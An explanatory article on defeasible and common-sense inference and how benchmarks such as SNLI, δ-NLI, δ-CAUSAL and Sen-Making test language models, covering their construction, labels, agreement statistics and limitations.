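# Testing whether language models make common-sense inferences: defeasible inference benchmarks and their limits

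## What is a defeasible inference, and why test language models on it?

A defeasible inference is a conclusion that is reasonable given the information available but that further information may weaken or overturn. Someone who hears that a drinking glass fell will suppose that it broke. If they then hear that it landed on a pile of laundry, a break seems much less likely, though it is still true that the glass fell. The example comes from *Thinking Like a Skeptic* (2020), by Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues, which brought this old topic from logic and philosophy into the testing of language models. These are the programs behind chatbots, and they learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues.

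Much ordinary thinking is defeasible. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock gives the example of a man who drops his keys and expects them to hit the ground because things usually do, though a tornado might lift them into the air. Pollock thought that any sophisticated reasoner in a somewhat unpredictable environment would probably need such inferences. Readers need them too, because writers leave out most of what they expect readers to infer. A program that reads a story or a medical history also has to infer what was left out, and withdraw an inference when a later sentence rules it out. To find out whether language models do this, researchers score different models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with agreed answers.

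Many of these benchmarks test common-sense inferences, which are conclusions about everyday situations that rely on knowledge most people share but the text does not state, such as that glass is brittle and laundry is soft. Common-sense inferences are mostly defeasible, but some defeasible inferences need hardly any knowledge from outside the text. For example, if a text states that linguists typically speak more than three languages and that Kim is a linguist, the conclusion that Kim speaks more than three is defeasible, but it follows almost entirely from what the text states.

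### Monotonic and non-monotonic inference

In a deductive argument the premises guarantee the conclusion. Given that all birds have feathers and that Tweety is a bird, Tweety has feathers, and no additional premise can remove that conclusion. Logicians call this property monotonicity. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, where Γ and Δ are sets of premises, p is a conclusion and ⊨ means "entails":

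If Γ ⊨ p, then Γ ∪ Δ ⊨ p.

In deductive logic, a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added. For example, the premises that Tweety is a bird and that all birds have feathers imply that Tweety has feathers. Anyone who comes to doubt that conclusion must therefore give up one of the premises.

A reader who believes that birds generally fly, and knows only that Tweety is a bird, concludes that Tweety flies. If the reader then learns that Tweety is a penguin, they drop the conclusion but keep both premises, because Tweety is still a bird and birds still generally fly. According to Pollock, defeasible arguments differ from deductive ones because new information can force a reasoner to retract the conclusion without retracting anything that led to it. This kind of inference is called non-monotonic.

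Writing the exceptions into the rule is not a practical way to restore monotonicity. The list of exceptions to "all birds fly" would include penguins, ostriches, nestlings and birds with broken wings, and it has no natural end. A reasoner who knew only that Tweety was a bird would also have to establish that Tweety was none of the things on the list before using the rule.

Aristotle discussed generalisations that hold only "for the most part", and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in 1949 that special circumstances can defeat the claim that a contract exists even when the standard definition is met. The subject became urgent for computer scientists in the 1960s, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wanted programs to reason about actions. They found that they needed a presumption that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Without it, a program that moved one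 block could not infer that the other blocks were still in place.

### Default rules and two kinds of defeater

In 1980 Raymond Reiter proposed a logic with a special sort of rule for such presumptions, the default rule. The rule for birds looks like this:

Bird(x) : Flies(x) / Flies(x)

The rule means that if x is a bird, and it is consistent with everything known that x flies, then the reasoner may conclude that x flies. The part before the colon is the prerequisite, which the reasoner must already accept. The part between the colon and the stroke is the justification, which needs no proof and only has to be consistent with the rest of what the reasoner accepts. The part after the stroke is the consequent, which the reasoner may then add. In this most common type of default, the justification and the consequent are the same formula.

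Suppose we know that Tweety is a bird, that Chilly is a penguin, that all penguins are birds and that no penguin flies. The rule lets us conclude that Tweety flies. Chilly is also a bird and so meets the rule's prerequisite, but the facts entail that Chilly does not fly, so the consistency check fails and the rule yields no conclusion. If we add the fact that Tweety is a penguin and apply the rule afresh, the check fails for Tweety too, and we can no longer conclude that Tweety flies. The non-monotonic behaviour comes entirely from this check, since adding facts can make it fail.

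Defaults can also conflict. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, a Republican Quaker satisfies the prerequisites of both rules, and whichever rule the reasoner applies first blocks the other. This produces two rival sets of conclusions, which Reiter calls extensions. On the usual reading of default logic, the reasoner may adopt either one. On a more cautious reading, the reasoner accepts only what holds in both, which leaves open whether the Republican Quaker is a pacifist.

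Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater, the information that overturns an inference. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the conclusion is false. For example, a traveller who has seen many swans, all of them white, infers that all swans are white, then sees a black one in Australia. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the link between the evidence and the conclusion. For example, an ornithologist named Herbert reports that not all swans are white, but Simon, whom the listener trusts, warns that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's warning removes the listener's reason to believe Herbert, but it isn't evidence that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist may be right by accident.

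After a good rebuttal, a reasoner should lean towards the opposite conclusion, but after an undercutting defeater they should return to whatever they thought before the evidence arrived. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Reiter's original system could not represent undercutting defeaters. Everyday examples can combine both kinds. The pile of laundry means that the fall is no longer a good reason to think the glass shattered, but anyone who knows that laundry is soft will also take it as some evidence that the glass is whole.

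### The first test set

By the late 1980s there were several competing logics of this sort and little agreement about which conclusions they should support. Vladimir Lifschitz responded with a list of 25 benchmark problems, presented at a workshop in 1988 and published the following year. According to *The Modal Logic Z Applied to Lifschitz's Benchmark Problems* (1993), he wanted to provide a standard for judging what a theory of non-monotonic reasoning could and could not do. These problems were the first test set for defeasible inference, and Lifschitz wrote them for logics, decades before language models could be tested on them.

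In the first problem, blocks A and B are heavy, heavy blocks are normally on this table, and A is not on this table. The prescribed answer is that B is on the table, because one exception to a default should not affect conclusions about any other object. Another problem is about the Republican Quaker, and the prescribed answer is that no conclusion follows. The problems require almost no knowledge of the world, because the default rules are in the text.

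Lifschitz based the prescribed answers on what researchers in the field generally accepted. Elio and Pelletier (1993), in *Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems*, tested whether other people would accept them. They rewrote the first four problems as short stories, such as one about two electric drills that belong in a utility cabinet, and had 80 psychology students write down what it was reasonable to conclude, with "can't tell" allowed as an answer. The students gave the prescribed answer 58.5% of the time and said they couldn't tell 17.6% of the time. In another 10% of cases, they concluded that the second object was in the same place as the exception. They gave other answers in the remaining cases.

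Details that the logics treat as irrelevant changed these figures considerably. When students were told only where the exception was not, and the two objects had little in common, 76% of answers matched the benchmark. When they were told where the exception actually was, and the story stressed how alike the objects were, only 45% did. It is hard to call the students wrong, because if two similar drills are kept in the same cabinet and one has ended up on the workbench, that is some evidence about where the other is. The first benchmark in this area therefore scored systems against a convention among specialists that ordinary reasoners followed only somewhat more often than not.

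### From formal logic to ordinary sentences

Language researchers came to the subject through practical applications. Search engines, question-answering programs and summarisers all need to recognise when one text supports another, and in 2005 the European research network PASCAL organised a shared test of that ability, the Recognising Textual Entailment challenge. In the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), the organisers Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini defined a text T as entailing a hypothesis H if the meaning of H can be inferred from that of T, "as would typically be interpreted by people". *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* repeats a later wording, that T entails H if "typically, a human reading T would infer that H ...".

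Both versions are deliberately looser than logical entailment. The organisers told their annotators to mark a pair as true when the inference was very probable but not certain. One of their texts mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. The organisers marked the pair true, though they conceded that in theory he could have been badly wounded and died of it in 1994. Textual entailment was therefore defeasible from the beginning, but the organisers kept doubtful cases out. They told annotators to avoid vague examples, and they discarded about a third of the pairs first written because the judges disagreed or the pair looked controversial.

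Like other such tests, the challenge scored systems by accuracy, the share of answers that match the gold label (the answer the benchmark counts as correct). The majority baseline is the accuracy a system would get by always giving the most common label. Half of the 800 test pairs were true and half false, so the baseline was 50%, and most of the sixteen competing groups scored between 50% and 60%.

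Natural language inference, or NLI, is the same task with a finer set of labels. Given a first sentence, the premise, a system must decide whether it entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the pair is neutral. The best-known collection is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, SNLI, which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) describe in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. It has 570,152 pairs, and about 2,500 paid online workers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and had to write three new captions "using only the caption and what you know about the world". The instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" as their example:

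| What the worker had to write | Example in the instructions | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A caption that is definitely true of the photo | There are animals outdoors. | entailment |
| A caption that might be true of it | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral |
| A caption that is definitely false of it | The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction |

Workers therefore knew the label before they wrote each sentence, and this later turned out to leave clues to the label in their wording. Bowman and colleagues checked about a tenth of the pairs by asking four more people to label each one. If at least three of the five labels, including the original, agreed, they used that label as gold. Only 2% of pairs had no such majority, but all five labels matched for just 58%, and agreement was weakest for the neutral label.

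SNLI has three labels in equal shares, so its majority baseline is about a third. In one comparison, Bowman and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction into a single "not entailed" label, which raised the baseline to 66%. A crude program that counted the edits needed to turn one sentence into the other then scored 71.9%, only 5.9 points above the baseline.

SNLI was large enough to make it practical to train neural networks on the task. In the years that followed, researchers usually used fine-tuning, taking a model already trained on general text and training it further on labelled examples from the benchmark. With prompting, researchers give the model the problem in words, sometimes with a few solved examples, and don't change its parameters. A fine-tuned model has seen thousands of items by the same writers as the test items, so it may have learned the writers' habits along with the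 task.

### Why a fixed label is not enough

A system that marks the hypothesis about the cardinal as true may have reasoned that people killed in a shootout usually die the same day, or it may have matched "killed" with "died" and found the same year nearby. Both methods earn the same score. They would lead to different answers if the system also read that the cardinal had died of his wounds the following January, because only a system that had drawn the inference from the story would have reason to withdraw it. Neither the 2005 challenge nor SNLI contains such a sentence. Rudinger and colleagues criticize both for recording the relation between a fixed premise and a fixed hypothesis without showing how new information changes it.

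The neutral label loses even more information, because it can stay the same when new evidence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. The hypothesis that the puppies are running to catch a stick is neutral with respect to the caption about two dogs. If a second caption adds that a boy has just thrown something across the field, the hypothesis becomes much more likely. If it adds instead that a rabbit is a few yards ahead of the dogs, the hypothesis becomes less likely. The correct label is still neutral in both cases. A test of defeasible inference therefore has to add a third sentence, called an update, and ask whether it makes the hypothesis more or less likely. Items in the δ-NLI dataset of Rudinger and colleagues have this form.

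## How is a benchmark of defeasible inference built?

δ-NLI, short for Defeasible NLI, contains about 231,000 updates that paid online workers wrote for roughly 44,000 hypotheses. Researchers still use it: *ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark of structured argument, comes with an evaluation on all 15,414 of δ-NLI's test items. What a score on those items means depends on what the makers asked the writers to do and how they checked the results. It helps to follow one item from start to finish, and Rudinger and colleagues supply a good one. Its premise is "Two men and a dog are standing among rolling green hills", and its hypothesis is that the men are farmers.

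### What the labels mean

Rudinger and colleagues build on the definition of textual entailment from the 2005 challenge, which relied on what a typical reader would infer. Given a premise P, they call a hypothesis H defeasible if some update U, consistent with P, would lead a human to find H less likely to be true. An update is a weakener if it would most likely have this effect on a human, and a strengthener if it would most likely lead a human to find H more likely to be true. Defeasibility in the older sense covers only giving up a conclusion, so strengtheners are an addition.

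The definition has an obvious reading in terms of probability. Writing Pr for probability, to keep it apart from the premise P:

U is a strengthener if Pr(H | P, U) > Pr(H | P).

U is a weakener if Pr(H | P, U) < Pr(H | P).

As an invented example, suppose that 100 photographs fit the caption about the hills and that the men are farmers in 20 of them. Before any update, the probability that the men are farmers is 0.20. Suppose also that the men wear backpacks in 2 of the 20 photographs of farmers and in 48 of the other 80. Learning about the backpacks leaves 50 photographs, of which 2 show farmers, so the probability falls to 0.04. If the men hold pitchforks in 6 of the photographs of farmers and in 1 of the others, learning about the pitchforks raises the probability to 6 out of 7, or about 0.86.

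Pitchforks are rare in this imaginary collection even among farmers. They strengthen the hypothesis because they are much rarer among everybody else. Bayes' rule puts this in general form:

Pr(H | P, U) / Pr(not H | P, U) = [Pr(H | P) / Pr(not H | P)] × [Pr(U | H, P) / Pr(U | not H, P)]

The odds on the hypothesis after the update equal the odds before it multiplied by a ratio, which is how common the update is when the hypothesis is true divided by how common it is when the hypothesis is false. An update strengthens a hypothesis when this ratio is above 1 and weakens it when below 1. For the pitchforks, the odds after the update are 20/80 × 0.30/0.0125 = 6, or six to one.

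The label records only whether the update makes the hypothesis more or less probable. An update that raised the probability from 0.20 to 0.30 would count as a strengthener, though the men would still probably not be farmers. If an update lowered the probability of a different hypothesis from 0.95 to 0.85, it would count as a weakener, though it would still be sensible to believe the hypothesis. The label therefore often doesn't settle the traditional question about a defeasible inference, which is whether the reasoner should now give up the conclusion. In some items the answer is clear from the update itself. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) quotes one in which a woman throws a bowling ball, the hypothesis is that she is getting a strike, and the update is that the ball goes in the gutter. That item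 is labelled "weakener", as is the one about backpacks.

The formula is also an interpretation, because Rudinger and colleagues define both labels by what a human would find more or less likely and collected no probabilities. If most people misjudged a piece of evidence, the label would reflect their mistake. In *Always Tell Me The Odds*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) later used the labels to constrain probabilities. They trained models to estimate the probability of a statement in a given context, and penalised estimates that went against the direction labelled in δ-NLI.

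Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, applied the formula more literally, asking models for the probability of a hypothesis without the update and then, in a separate query, with it. In all 15 combinations of model and settings, the estimates moved in the labelled direction by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, for example, raised its estimates by 25.9 points after strengtheners and lowered them by 24.7 after weakeners. Jhang does not judge whether these shifts are too large or too small, because δ-NLI includes no human figure to compare them with.

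### Three sources of hypotheses

Rudinger and colleagues took their premises and hypotheses from three existing datasets. The resulting parts of δ-NLI are called δ-SNLI, δ-ATOMIC and δ-SOCIAL.

| Part | Premise | Hypothesis | A strengthener | A weakener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ-SNLI | Two men and a dog are standing among rolling green hills. | The men are farmers. | The dog is a sheep dog. | The men are studying a tour map. |
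| δ-ATOMIC | PersonX has a pool party | Because PersonX wanted to hangout with friends | It was PersonX's birthday | PersonX was having a family reunion |
| δ-SOCIAL | (none) | You should help your family with funeral expenses. | They have asked you to chip in | You are not financially stable to help out |

The first source is SNLI, the collection of photograph captions described above. Rudinger and colleagues took about 10,000 pairs from it. Nearly all were neutral, and a few were pairs on which SNLI's annotators had reached no majority. In a neutral pair, an update can make the hypothesis either more or less likely. The item about the farmers comes from SNLI, where a worker who saw the caption about the hills wrote "The men are farmers" as something that might be true.

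The second is *ATOMIC*, a collection of if-then statements about everyday events that Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) built to give machines common-sense knowledge. They took 24,000 common event phrases from stories, books and other texts, and replaced the people in them with placeholders such as PersonX. They then asked workers questions about each event, such as why PersonX did it, what PersonX needed to do first and how PersonX would feel afterwards. This produced 877,000 statements in nine categories. δ-ATOMIC uses the six categories that concern PersonX, with the event as the premise and the worker's answer as the hypothesis. For instance, if PersonX adopts a cat, others may see PersonX as seeking companionship, but this is less likely if PersonX needs a barn cat to deal with mice.

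The third source is social norms. Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, showed workers one-sentence situations and asked for the rules of thumb behind them, phrased as one would explain good behaviour to a five-year-old. One such rule was "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Rudinger and colleagues drew 10,000 of these rules at random and used each as a hypothesis without a premise.

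The word "weakener" means rather different things across these three sources. An ATOMIC hypothesis is often something a reader would expect by default, so a weakener can defeat an inference the reader would have drawn. In δ-SNLI, a weakener often makes an open possibility less likely without giving the reader any conclusion to withdraw, since few readers would conclude from the caption alone that the two men are farmers. In δ-SOCIAL, a weakener describes an exception to a general rule, which makes this part the closest to the default logics of the 1980s. The probability formula fits this part least well, because being short of money affects whether a rule about funeral expenses applies more than it affects how probable the rule is.

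### Writing the updates

Rudinger and colleagues recruited writers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Applicants took a paid test with six pairs from SNLI, some easy to defeat and some difficult, and the researchers read the answers themselves. They accepted the 230 people who wrote both an acceptable strengthener and an acceptable weakener for at least four of the six pairs. Pay averaged over $15 an hour across all the tasks.

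For each pair, a writer had to produce one strengthener and one weakener. The instructions suggested a method for weakeners, which was to imagine a situation where the premise is true and the hypothesis false, and then describe something about it. For norms, writers completed a thought beginning with "unless" or "especially if". Several shortcuts were off limits. Here is how the rules apply to the farmers, with invented examples of forbidden sentences:

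- No update may contradict the premise, so "The men are in an underground car park" would fail.
- A weakener may not negate or directly contradict the hypothesis, which excludes "The men are not farmers".
- A strengthener may not repeat or rephrase the hypothesis, which excludes "The men farm for a living".

The writers offered three weakeners, which were that the men are wearing backpacks, that one of them is using binoculars, and that they are studying a tour map. The three strengtheners were that the men are holding pitchforks, that they are facing their granary, and that the dog is a sheep dog. The men's occupation doesn't appear in any of the six sentences, so a reader has to know what farmers and hikers tend to carry, own and look at to tell whether each one strengthens or weakens the inference. The item is meant to test this knowledge.

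Writers also had to avoid stereotyped assumptions about people based on race, religion, gender and similar traits. If they could not think of a permissible update, they could tick a box marked "impossible". Jhang counted 238 rows with this box ticked, about 6% of the 3,860 rows in the development and test files of δ-SNLI.

Two details of the instructions to writers affect what the benchmark measures. By definition, a weakener only has to make the hypothesis less likely, but the instructions asked for one that would make people "much less likely" to believe it, with a matching phrase for strengtheners. So the dataset probably contains more blunt evidence, such as pitchforks, than an ordinary story or report would. The instructions also said that in most cases the hypothesis was very likely to be true given the premise, which poorly describes the neutral pairs from SNLI.

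According to Rudinger and colleagues, five workers wrote updates for each premise-hypothesis pair. That matches the totals for δ-SNLI and δ-SOCIAL, which have about five strengtheners per hypothesis. δ-ATOMIC has 24,000 pairs but only 21,690 strengtheners, so most of its pairs seem to have had a single writer. The δ-SNLI test set has 1,837 updates but only 203 different pairs, or about nine updates per pair, so it covers fairly few situations.

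### Checking the updates

Three workers then rated each update on a five-point scale from "weakens a lot" to "strengthens a lot", with "neutral" in the middle. For the tour map, a rater who agreed with the writer would choose one of the two weakening options. Rudinger and colleagues summarised the raters' agreement with Krippendorff's α, a statistic that allows for agreement by luck:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

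D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the ratings and reassigned them at random. Perfect agreement gives an α of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The α of 0.62 for δ-SNLI means the raters disagreed 38% as much as they would have by chance.

| Part | Krippendorff's α | Strengtheners that raters recognised | Weakeners that raters recognised | Weakeners on which raters did not agree |
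|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ-SNLI | 0.62 | 89.7% | 77.2% | 12.9% |
| δ-ATOMIC | 0.67 | 87.4% | 69.0% | 18.1% |
| δ-SOCIAL | 0.69 | 90.1% | 84.6% | 10.2% |

Raters recognised strengtheners more often than weakeners in every part, and by 18 points in δ-ATOMIC, where they judged 11.1% of the weakeners to be strengtheners. Rudinger and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the rules may have contributed to it. A writer can strengthen a hypothesis by adding a typical detail, but a weakener has to fit the premise and count against the hypothesis without denying it, and the result can be feeble. In one published example, the premise is that an old man is crafting something in his workshop, and the hypothesis is that he is working. The weakener is that he is wearing pyjamas and chuckling, which is compatible with working.

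The disputed updates seem to have stayed in the dataset. The development and test portions of δ-SNLI contain 398 pairs, for which five writers could have produced at most 3,980 updates. The files have 3,860 rows, so probably few updates were removed after the ratings came in. The gold label is therefore the effect the writer intended, even when three other people could not agree that the update had that effect. Jhang rated 20 of the δ-SNLI updates without seeing the labels and agreed with 17. Of the other three, two seemed to have no effect and one seemed to have the opposite effect.

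### Whose norms are they?

The raters agreed most about norms, but raters who share a culture tend to agree about its rules. Forbes and colleagues say their collection covers the judgements of English-speaking cultures in North America. They took the situations from two Reddit forums, the archives of the advice column Dear Abby and a set of short everyday stories. They also point out that acts such as punching someone may be judged similarly in many places, but acts such as greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek are not.

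The public version of the collection has no information about who the workers were, so for *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), researchers had to ask its creators for the workers' gender, age and income. δ-NLI adds further judgements to this material. One group of people decided what counted as an exception to each rule, and another decided whether the exception was a good one.

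δ-SOCIAL pairs the rule that you should help your family with funeral expenses with the weakener that you are not financially stable. Someone from a community where relatives must contribute whatever their means might reasonably say that this does not weaken the rule, but the benchmark would count that answer as wrong. Rudinger and colleagues warn that these updates are subjective and often depend on culture, and they ask readers to treat them as a description of social norms and not as a guide to conduct. A high score on δ-SOCIAL therefore shows that a model can predict the judgements of the benchmark's crowdworkers.

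### Choosing the label

Rudinger and colleagues set two tasks with the finished dataset. The first is classification, in which the model receives the premise, the hypothesis and one update, and must label the update a strengthener or a weakener. In the farmers example, the input might be the caption as the premise, "The men are farmers" as the hypothesis and "The men are studying a tour map" as the update, and the correct label would be "weakener". There is no label for an update that makes no difference.

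They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 115 million parameters, on the training portion of each part. These are its accuracies on the test items when it saw everything available:

| Part | RoBERTa | Humans | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ-SNLI | 81.6% | 83.6% | 50.3% |
| δ-ATOMIC | 78.3% | 78.2% | 50.5% |
| δ-SOCIAL | 86.2% | 87.6% | 51.6% |

A small model from 2019 was thus within two points of the human score on every part and slightly above it on one. This may not mean that the model could judge evidence about everyday situations nearly as well as a person. The human figures are within 0.3 points of the average of the two recognition rates from the rating stage, so they appear to measure how often the raters recovered the writer's intention. If so, the people and the model were taking different tests. The raters could choose a neutral option or disagree with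 one another, and either lowered the human score. RoBERTa had to choose one of two labels, so on an update that people found ambiguous, a guess would be right half the time.

RoBERTa had trained on tens of thousands of updates from the same pool of 230 writers, so its score may partly reflect their habits. Rudinger and colleagues found that a model could guess the label better than chance from the update alone. Later models scored well above humans, with GPT-4o reaching 92.6% on δ-SNLI in *NLI under the Microscope* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2025).

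### Writing the update

In the second task, the model receives the premise, the hypothesis and the word "strengthener" or "weakener", and has to write an update that has that effect. For the two men on the hills, a weakener could be something like the tour map. Rudinger and colleagues compare this to thinking like a sceptic, who has to find the weak point in a claim without help.

They preferred the generation task because classification had turned out to be easy for RoBERTa, and because they thought generation was less vulnerable to annotation artefacts, the patterns in human writing that reveal the gold label. A classifier can exploit a word that appears more often in weakeners, but a generator that had learned the same pattern would still need to write a whole sentence that fits the two men on the hillside.

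Generated weakeners are hard to mark because there is no single correct answer, and the six human-written updates about the farmers are a tiny sample of the possible updates. The usual automatic measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases that a model's sentence shares with the reference sentences people wrote, so a good weakener about a rental car parked behind the men would score badly. Rudinger and colleagues therefore had workers rate the sentences from the two best kinds of model on the same five-point scale as before. A generated weakener counted as correct if the workers judged that it weakened the inference.

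| Part | BART-large | GPT2-XL | Human writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ-SNLI | 38.2% | 64.4% | 83.5% |
| δ-ATOMIC | 30.2% | 61.9% | 78.3% |
| δ-SOCIAL | 34.5% | 68.2% | 86.6% |

GPT2-XL, with about 1.5 billion parameters, was the best fine-tuned model but still trailed the human writers by 16 to 19 points. The automatic measures were misleading. On δ-SNLI, BART-large had a higher BLEU score than GPT2-XL (17.0 against 15.7), but people accepted its sentences far less often. Both models did worse on weakeners than on strengtheners, by 17 points for GPT2-XL and 34 for BART-large.

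Rudinger and colleagues sorted 150 of the generated updates by hand to see what was going wrong. Some of the good ones were quite inventive. Asked to weaken the norm that it is rude to point out someone's weight problem, one model wrote "You are a nutritionist". Other updates were irrelevant or broke the rules. Asked to strengthen the hypothesis that a child has paint all over their hands, a model wrote that the child's hands were covered in paint, which repeats the hypothesis. Another update contradicted its premise by having PersonX drive PersonY to the airport, when the premise said that PersonX was picking PersonY up there. Asked to strengthen the norm that it is wrong to kill an animal, a model wrote "You are trying to save the life of a child", which plausibly weakens the norm instead.

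Rudinger and colleagues also tested whether the models distinguished strengtheners from weakeners at all. They took the top five of each that a model produced for the same input and checked whether any sentence appeared in both lists. None should, because a sentence cannot make the same hypothesis both more and less likely. For BART, the lists overlapped on more than 96% of inputs in every part of the dataset. For GPT-2 models, they overlapped on between 34% and 48%. The models had evidently learned to write sentences on the right subject, but often these had no firm connection to the requested effect. A classification score would not have exposed this, because a classifier doesn't have to write the evidence itself.

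Generation is the better test, but every new model needs a new round of human ratings. Classification can be marked in seconds and gives the same result each time, whereas each generated sentence needs several paid judgements from raters who agree only moderately with one another. The ratings also cover only part of the skill. Rudinger and colleagues tested whether a model could find one acceptable update, not whether it could find most of the important ones, so a model that always raised the same valid objection would score well.

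### The same scheme for cause and effect

Cui, Milikic and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Defeasibility in Causal Reasoning*, adapted the design to causal claims. Each item in their dataset, δ-CAUSAL, has a cause and an effect instead of a premise and a hypothesis, plus a supporter and a defeater. In one example, the cause is that a football team receives lots of funding, and the effect is that it wins the league years later. The supporter is that a team with enough money can hire excellent coaches and players. The defeater is that the funding is lost to corruption months later.

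Cui and colleagues collected 11,245 supporters and as many defeaters for δ-CAUSAL in four stages. First, workers wrote causes and effects in ten domains, from health to politics. They kept returning to the same ideas, such as exercise and weight loss, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 models generate 200 keywords per domain as prompts. The effect had to come months, years, decades or centuries after the cause, because a long gap leaves more time for something to interfere. In the second stage, workers wrote a supporter and a defeater for each causal pair. Three annotators then voted on each pair in the third stage and on each supporter and defeater in the fourth. Every checking task also contained an item with a known answer, and the researchers threw out the votes of anyone who got it wrong. Unlike δ-NLI, δ-CAUSAL keeps only material that passed such a vote.

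The formal definition has the same shape as before. If CS(C → E) is the strength with which cause C leads to effect E, on a scale from 0 to 1, then adding a supporter A should raise it and adding a defeater D should lower it:

CS(C + D → E) < CS(C → E) < CS(C + A → E)

However, the supporters often differ in kind from δ-NLI's strengtheners. The supporter about money paying for good coaches gives a general explanation of the link, which most readers already knew, whereas the strengthener about the sheep dog adds a new fact about the scene. Some defeaters are also doubtful claims about the world. In one example the researchers gave annotators, John takes up smoking and develops heart disease and stroke decades later, and the defeater is that nicotine "has been shown to soothe the heart".

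Because every item has both a supporter and a defeater, Cui and colleagues could use the dataset to test existing formulas for measuring causal strength. CEQ, which relies on how often words occur together, correctly gave a higher score after 83.1% of supporters but correctly gave a lower one after only 17.5% of defeaters. Almost any additional text on the subject raised its estimate. ROCK, a second formula, had the opposite tendency and was correct on 32.5% of supporters and 68.6% of defeaters. Testing on supporters alone would have put CEQ far ahead of ROCK and hidden the fault in both.

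The generation task used a stronger model than δ-NLI did, but the results were similar. Three language-processing experts accepted 88.2% of the supporters and 83.8% of the defeaters that GPT-3.5 wrote, compared with 92.7% and 94.5% for the human writers. GPT-3.5 sometimes denied the effect instead of giving a reason to doubt it. It had the lowest BLEU score of the five models tested, behind much smaller models that had been trained on the workers' sentences and learned their phrasing.

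## What does a test of whether a sentence makes sense measure?

An item in δ-NLI records how a new sentence changes a conclusion. A year before that dataset appeared, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Does It Make Sense?*, tried to test common sense with a simpler judgement. They objected that existing benchmarks reached it only indirectly, through tasks such as working out what a pronoun refers to or predicting the next event. They wanted a direct measure of what they called "sense making capability", and built a benchmark from pairs of sentences like these:

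- He put a turkey into the fridge.
- He put an elephant into the fridge.

In the first task, Sen-Making, the model has to choose the sentence that makes sense. In the second, Explanation, it has to pick the reason why the other sentence does not:

- An elephant is much bigger than a fridge.
- Elephants are usually grey while fridges are usually white.
- An elephant cannot eat a fridge.

All three reasons are true, but only the first explains what is wrong with putting an elephant into a fridge.

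### Why the sentences come in pairs

Wang and colleagues decided against showing the model one sentence at a time and asking whether it makes sense, because almost any yes-or-no answer has a counterexample. For example, a man can put an elephant into a fridge if it is a toy elephant.

The judgement that the elephant sentence makes no sense is therefore a defeasible inference. Readers assume a live elephant and a kitchen fridge because nothing in the sentence suggests anything else, and adding the word "toy" would defeat that assumption. Comparing two sentences avoids this problem, since even someone who has thought of toys will agree that the turkey sentence is more reasonable.

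Comparing two sentences is also easier than judging whether a single sentence makes sense. A model can pass by ranking the turkey sentence as slightly more plausible than the elephant sentence even if it rates both as normal, just as a δ-NLI label gives the direction of a change but not its size. The model also doesn't have to detect that anything is wrong, because the task guarantees that one of the two sentences is faulty.

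Wang and colleagues had annotators write 2,021 items, which two of the researchers then checked. The writers had to stick to everyday knowledge, keep the sentences similar in length and reuse words such as "elephant" and "fridge" in the wrong reasons. The wrong reasons also had to be true in themselves, because models had done well on the Story Cloze test without using the stories.

At least three people then answered each item, and the researchers rewrote or dropped any item that more than half got wrong. People scored 99.1% on choosing the sentence and 97.8% on choosing the reason. These scores come from items already selected for being easy for people, so they don't show how often people generally agree about what makes sense.

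### Scoring a sentence by its words

The models tested in 2019 were ELMo and BERT, two language models released the year before. Neither could answer a question put to it in words, so Wang and colleagues gave each sentence a score based on the probabilities of its words:

score = [P(w₁) × P(w₂) × … × P(wₙ)]^(−1/n)

Here n is the number of words, and P(w₁) is the probability the model gives to the first word, given all the others. Improbable words raise the score, and the researchers counted the sentence with the lower score as the model's choice. The exponent averages over the words, so that a sentence does not score higher just because it is longer.

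Suppose a model gives "turkey" a probability of 0.02 in its sentence and "elephant" a probability of 0.0005, and gives each of the other six words a probability of 0.5 in both sentences. The turkey sentence then scores (0.5⁶ × 0.02)^(−1/7), or about 3.2, and the elephant sentence scores about 5.4, so the model has chosen correctly.

This calculation doesn't use the size of an elephant. If the sensible sentence had used the much rarer word "pheasant", the model might have given that word a probability of only 0.0002. The sentence would then score 6.1, worse than the elephant sentence, even though a pheasant fits in a fridge.

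| Model | Choosing the sentence | Choosing the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| ELMo | 69.4% | 33.4% |
| BERT | 70.1% | 45.6% |
| ELMo, fine-tuned | 74.1% | 34.6% |
| Humans | 99.1% | 97.8% |

Both models did clearly better than chance at choosing the sentence, but ELMo did only about as well as chance at choosing the reason. Wang and colleagues suggest that BERT did better on the reasons because its training had included judging whether one sentence follows another. The scoring method may have lowered both models' scores. The researchers scored each reason by joining it to the bad sentence with the words "is against common sense because", and a model might give such an unusual sentence a low probability even if it had learned the relevant facts about elephants.

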